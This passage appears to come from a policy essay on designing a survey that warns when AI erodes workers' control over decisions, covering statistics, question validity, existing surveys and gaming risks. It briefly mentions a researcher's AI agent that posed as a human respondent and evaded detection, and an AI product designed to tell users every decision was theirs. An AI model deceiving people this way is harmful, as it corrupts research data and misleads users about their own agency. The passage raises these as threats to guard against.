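Real samples are also less precise than the formula assumes, because researchers have to give more weight to groups that rarely take part. The design effect measures this loss of precision. Butt and colleagues report design effects of 1.43 to 1.54 for the British samples, so their 2,824 face-to-face interviews were about as precise as 1,969 from a simple random sample. With a design effect of 1.5, the panel would need about 2,350 people instead of 1,570. If a fifth of the panel dropped out within a year, the organisers would have to start with about 2,940.

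These numbers are for the whole workforce. A panel of 1,570 spread over 200 occupations has about eight people in each, which is far too few. Detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in a single occupation takes about 98 people even at a correlation of 0.75, or 19,600 for all 200, before allowing for dropout and design effects. Combining the occupations into 20 groups with similar tasks and AI adoption would reduce this to about 1,960 people, but a group average could hide a large fall in one occupation.

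### How many alarms would be right?

Even a survey that reliably detects falls in reported control could give mostly false alarms if few occupations lose influence. In an invented example, 20 of 200 occupations will lose influence over the next few years. The survey flags 70% of those 20 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 180, so 36 of its 50 flags are false alarms.

| | Will lose influence | Will not | Total |
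|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 144 | 150 |

Only 14 of the 50 alarms (28%) are right, but picking occupations at random would be right just 10% of the time.

A larger sample wouldn't remove most of the false alarms. At the 5% level, sampling error would produce an apparent fall in only four or five of the 180 occupations. The other 31 or so false alarms would have to be real falls in reported control with a cause other than AI, such as a pay dispute or a government reform like the literacy hour.

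A second test can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose inspectors test the 50 flagged occupations with planted errors, and confirm 12 of the 14 real losses but also 6 of the 36 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right then rises from 28% to 67% (12 of 18), but the second test misses two real losses that the survey caught. An alarm from the survey alone therefore justifies an inspection, but not a new law.

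### Does the same answer mean the same thing?

A survey can compare years only if its questions have measurement invariance, the property that the same score means the same thing in different groups or years. To test for it, researchers use a model of how people answer each question:

answer = starting point + slope × felt discretion + error

Suppose a question has a starting point of 1 and a slope of 1, so workers whose felt discretion averages 2 give an average answer of 3. Two years later, average felt discretion has fallen to 1.7, but the starting point has risen to 1.3 because people have become more generous in answering the question. The average answer is still 3, so the survey shows no change.

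The test has three steps. Researchers first check whether the questions group together in the same way each year (configural invariance). They then require each question to have the same slope every year (metric invariance), and finally the same starting point (scalar invariance). Comparing averages requires all three. At each step, the researchers measure how much worse the model fits the data, often with the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit. A drop of more than 0.01 usually counts as a failure.

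In *Validating the AIM–N*, Maska, Vlachopanou and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a questionnaire about AI and motivation answered by 904 students, mostly in Greece. They compared five groups, from students who never used AI to those who used it very often. Requiring equal slopes lowered the index only from 0.952 to 0.947, but requiring equal starting points lowered it to 0.929, which is a failure. The questionnaire narrowly passed once the researchers let two questions have a different starting point for students who never used AI. One of these questions was about autonomy with AI, which non-users may have had little basis for answering. This is another reason to leave AI out of the discretion questions.

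Researchers running an agency survey should apply this test between years and between occupations. But the test needs several questions on the same topic, so it doesn't work for the single questions about life control and politics. It also can't detect a shift that affects all the discretion questions equally, because such a shift looks the same as a real change in discretion.

### Rating imaginary colleagues

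Anchoring vignettes can detect a shift in the standards people use to rate their own agency. These are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. The descriptions stay the same, so if respondents rate them differently from one year to the next, their standards have probably changed.

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) tested the method in parts of China and Mexico. The researchers asked 981 people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose neighbours were about to vote in a candidate who had promised to fix the problem, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

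Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Adjusting for how respondents rated the vignettes reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the vignette character Moses.

For task discretion, the vignettes could describe three people who answer customers' complaints:

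- Priya writes every reply and decides what compensation to offer.
- Tom receives a finished reply from software and may change anything in it.
- Lena receives a finished reply from software and needs a manager's permission to change it.

Suppose that in 2027 a worker reports having "a fair amount" of influence, and rates Priya's as "a great deal", Tom's as "not much" and Lena's as "none at all". In 2029 the worker's own answer is the same, but the worker now rates Tom's influence as "a fair amount" too. King and colleagues' simplest method scores only the worker's position relative to the other three, from 1 (below Lena) to 7 (above Priya), so the score falls from 5 (between Tom and Priya) to 4 (level with Tom).

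The method assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the imaginary people, and that everyone understands each description in the same way. The second assumption could fail as technology changes, so the descriptions should describe what Tom is allowed to do and leave out how the software works. Vignettes also can't correct for the illusion of control, because a worker who wrongly believes that their edits matter will still rate themselves above Tom.

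To save money, researchers can ask each respondent about only one vignette and use a statistical model to combine the answers. King and colleagues also suggest including vignettes in only some waves. A warning system should include them in every wave so that researchers can tell whether respondents' standards changed between waves.

### Which existing surveys could carry the questions?

Britain's Skills and Employment Survey already includes the discretion questions and asks about AI. Henseke and colleagues report that 20% of workers used software that incorporates AI. But the survey runs too rarely to serve as a warning system, and it interviews different people each time.

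The NatCen Opinion Panel, which the same research organisation runs mostly online, is more promising. In 2023 it completed the whole British questionnaire in under three months, whereas the face-to-face interviews took ten. Of the members invited in Great Britain, 64% answered the first part, and 91% of those answered the second part a few weeks later. The response rate is only between 3% and 9% if it also counts everyone who refused to join the panel or left it. Even so, the online sample matched the population better than the face-to-face sample on age, region and education, partly because the researchers had already adjusted it for people who didn't respond.

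Moving a long-running survey online can change the answers by itself. A companion report, also titled *Skills and Employment Survey 2024* (Butt, Jessop and colleagues, 2025), compared the two versions. Answers to 161 of 312 questions differed by an average of at least 3 percentage points, and most of the differences remained after the researchers allowed for who took part. People tended to give less positive answers online. A survey that switched could therefore show a loss of control that never happened, so the organisers should run both versions side by side for at least one year.

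WFH Research's *Questions and Responses* (2026) contains the August 2026 questionnaire for a US survey of up to 8,000 people. The questions cover in detail how often people use generative AI at work, but not how much say they have. The list of AI products includes "NimbusSage" and "HyperionMax", which seem to be names invented to catch careless respondents. Adding the discretion questions would be quick, but the survey draws a separate sample each time and would need about 6,270 workers in each one.

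The US Current Population Survey returns to the same addresses a year later, and the Scottish Government's *Long term survey strategy* lists it as a panel. With about 60,000 households, it is one of the few surveys large enough to give results for many separate occupations.

Researchers could test part of the idea with existing data. HILDA, the Australian panel that Kaiser and Oswald used, has asked workers every year since 2001 whether they have a lot of freedom to decide how to do their work. The test would be whether falls in that freedom predicted later job losses in occupations that computers have already changed. If they didn't, there would be less reason to expect such falls to give warning about AI.

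Surveys that pay anyone who signs up online are a poor choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in fraudulent survey-taking. It also describes an AI agent, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that answered like a person and evaded detection. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings about AI are overstated, though one of the researchers works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents.

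AI-generated answers are a particular problem for a survey about agency, because people who hand most tasks to AI may hand over the questionnaire too, and their own answers matter most. Choosing respondents at random from a list of addresses keeps out professional survey-takers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which tested countermeasures on 250 people, recommends telling respondents clearly whether they may use AI, asking whether they did, and tracking keystrokes.

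### Who should run it, and how could employers game it?

A national statistics office or a university institute should run the survey, with funding guaranteed for at least ten years. The British survey has no permanent funder, and its sample has ranged from 2,467 to 7,787 depending on how much money its organisers could raise. Ministers shouldn't control the questions or the publication date, since one question is about them. The organisers would also have to check their interviewers' work. Butt and colleagues report that follow-up calls exposed 39 falsified interviews in 2024.

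AI companies and employers hold useful records, but they have an interest in the result. Once a published score affects their reputation, they may benefit from raising it without giving anyone more influence. An employer could let staff choose among three nearly identical drafts, or add a "refuse" button that nobody has time to use. An AI company could design its product to tell users that every decision was theirs. This might work, because in one earlier experiment people judged that they had caused an outcome because the experimenters told them so. Override records are even easier to manipulate, since a manager can set a quota for overrides.

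Several precautions would make it harder for employers to influence the results. The organisers should contact people at home, so that employers don't know who is taking part, and publish results by occupation without naming firms. Inspectors should keep the planted errors secret and replace them often. Governments shouldn't tie subsidies or fines to the survey answers, because that would give employers a reason to coach their staff.

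### What would count as a warning, and what as a failure?

The organisers should publish their rules before the first interview, so that they can't choose a favourable interpretation later. Any thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary, but these would suit a survey with about 100 people in each group of occupations. Either of two results should trigger an inspection:

- Task discretion, corrected with the vignettes, falls by at least 0.2 standard deviations in a year compared with all the occupations that have little AI, and fewer workers say they could have refused or changed their latest decision.
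- The share of workers who say software proposed the options rises by at least 20 percentage points in two years, even if reported discretion stays the same.

The second rule covers agenda control, which people may never notice. If the inspectors find that people's objections change fewer outcomes than before, the organisers should issue a public warning.

The survey should count as a failed early warning if, after five years, adding falls in reported discretion to the external indicators' own past values doesn't improve forecasts of those indicators. It should also count as failed if inspectors confirm losses no more often in flagged occupations than in others. Testing this second condition requires inspecting many randomly chosen unflagged occupations. In the invented example, only 6 of the 150 unflagged occupations lose influence, so 15 random inspections would find fewer than one of them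 on average.

If the survey fails, the money would be better spent on planted errors and on experiments with AI shortlists, which don't depend on anyone noticing a loss. If no occupation loses influence during the five years, the organisers will learn only how often the survey gives false alarms, not whether it can detect a real loss.
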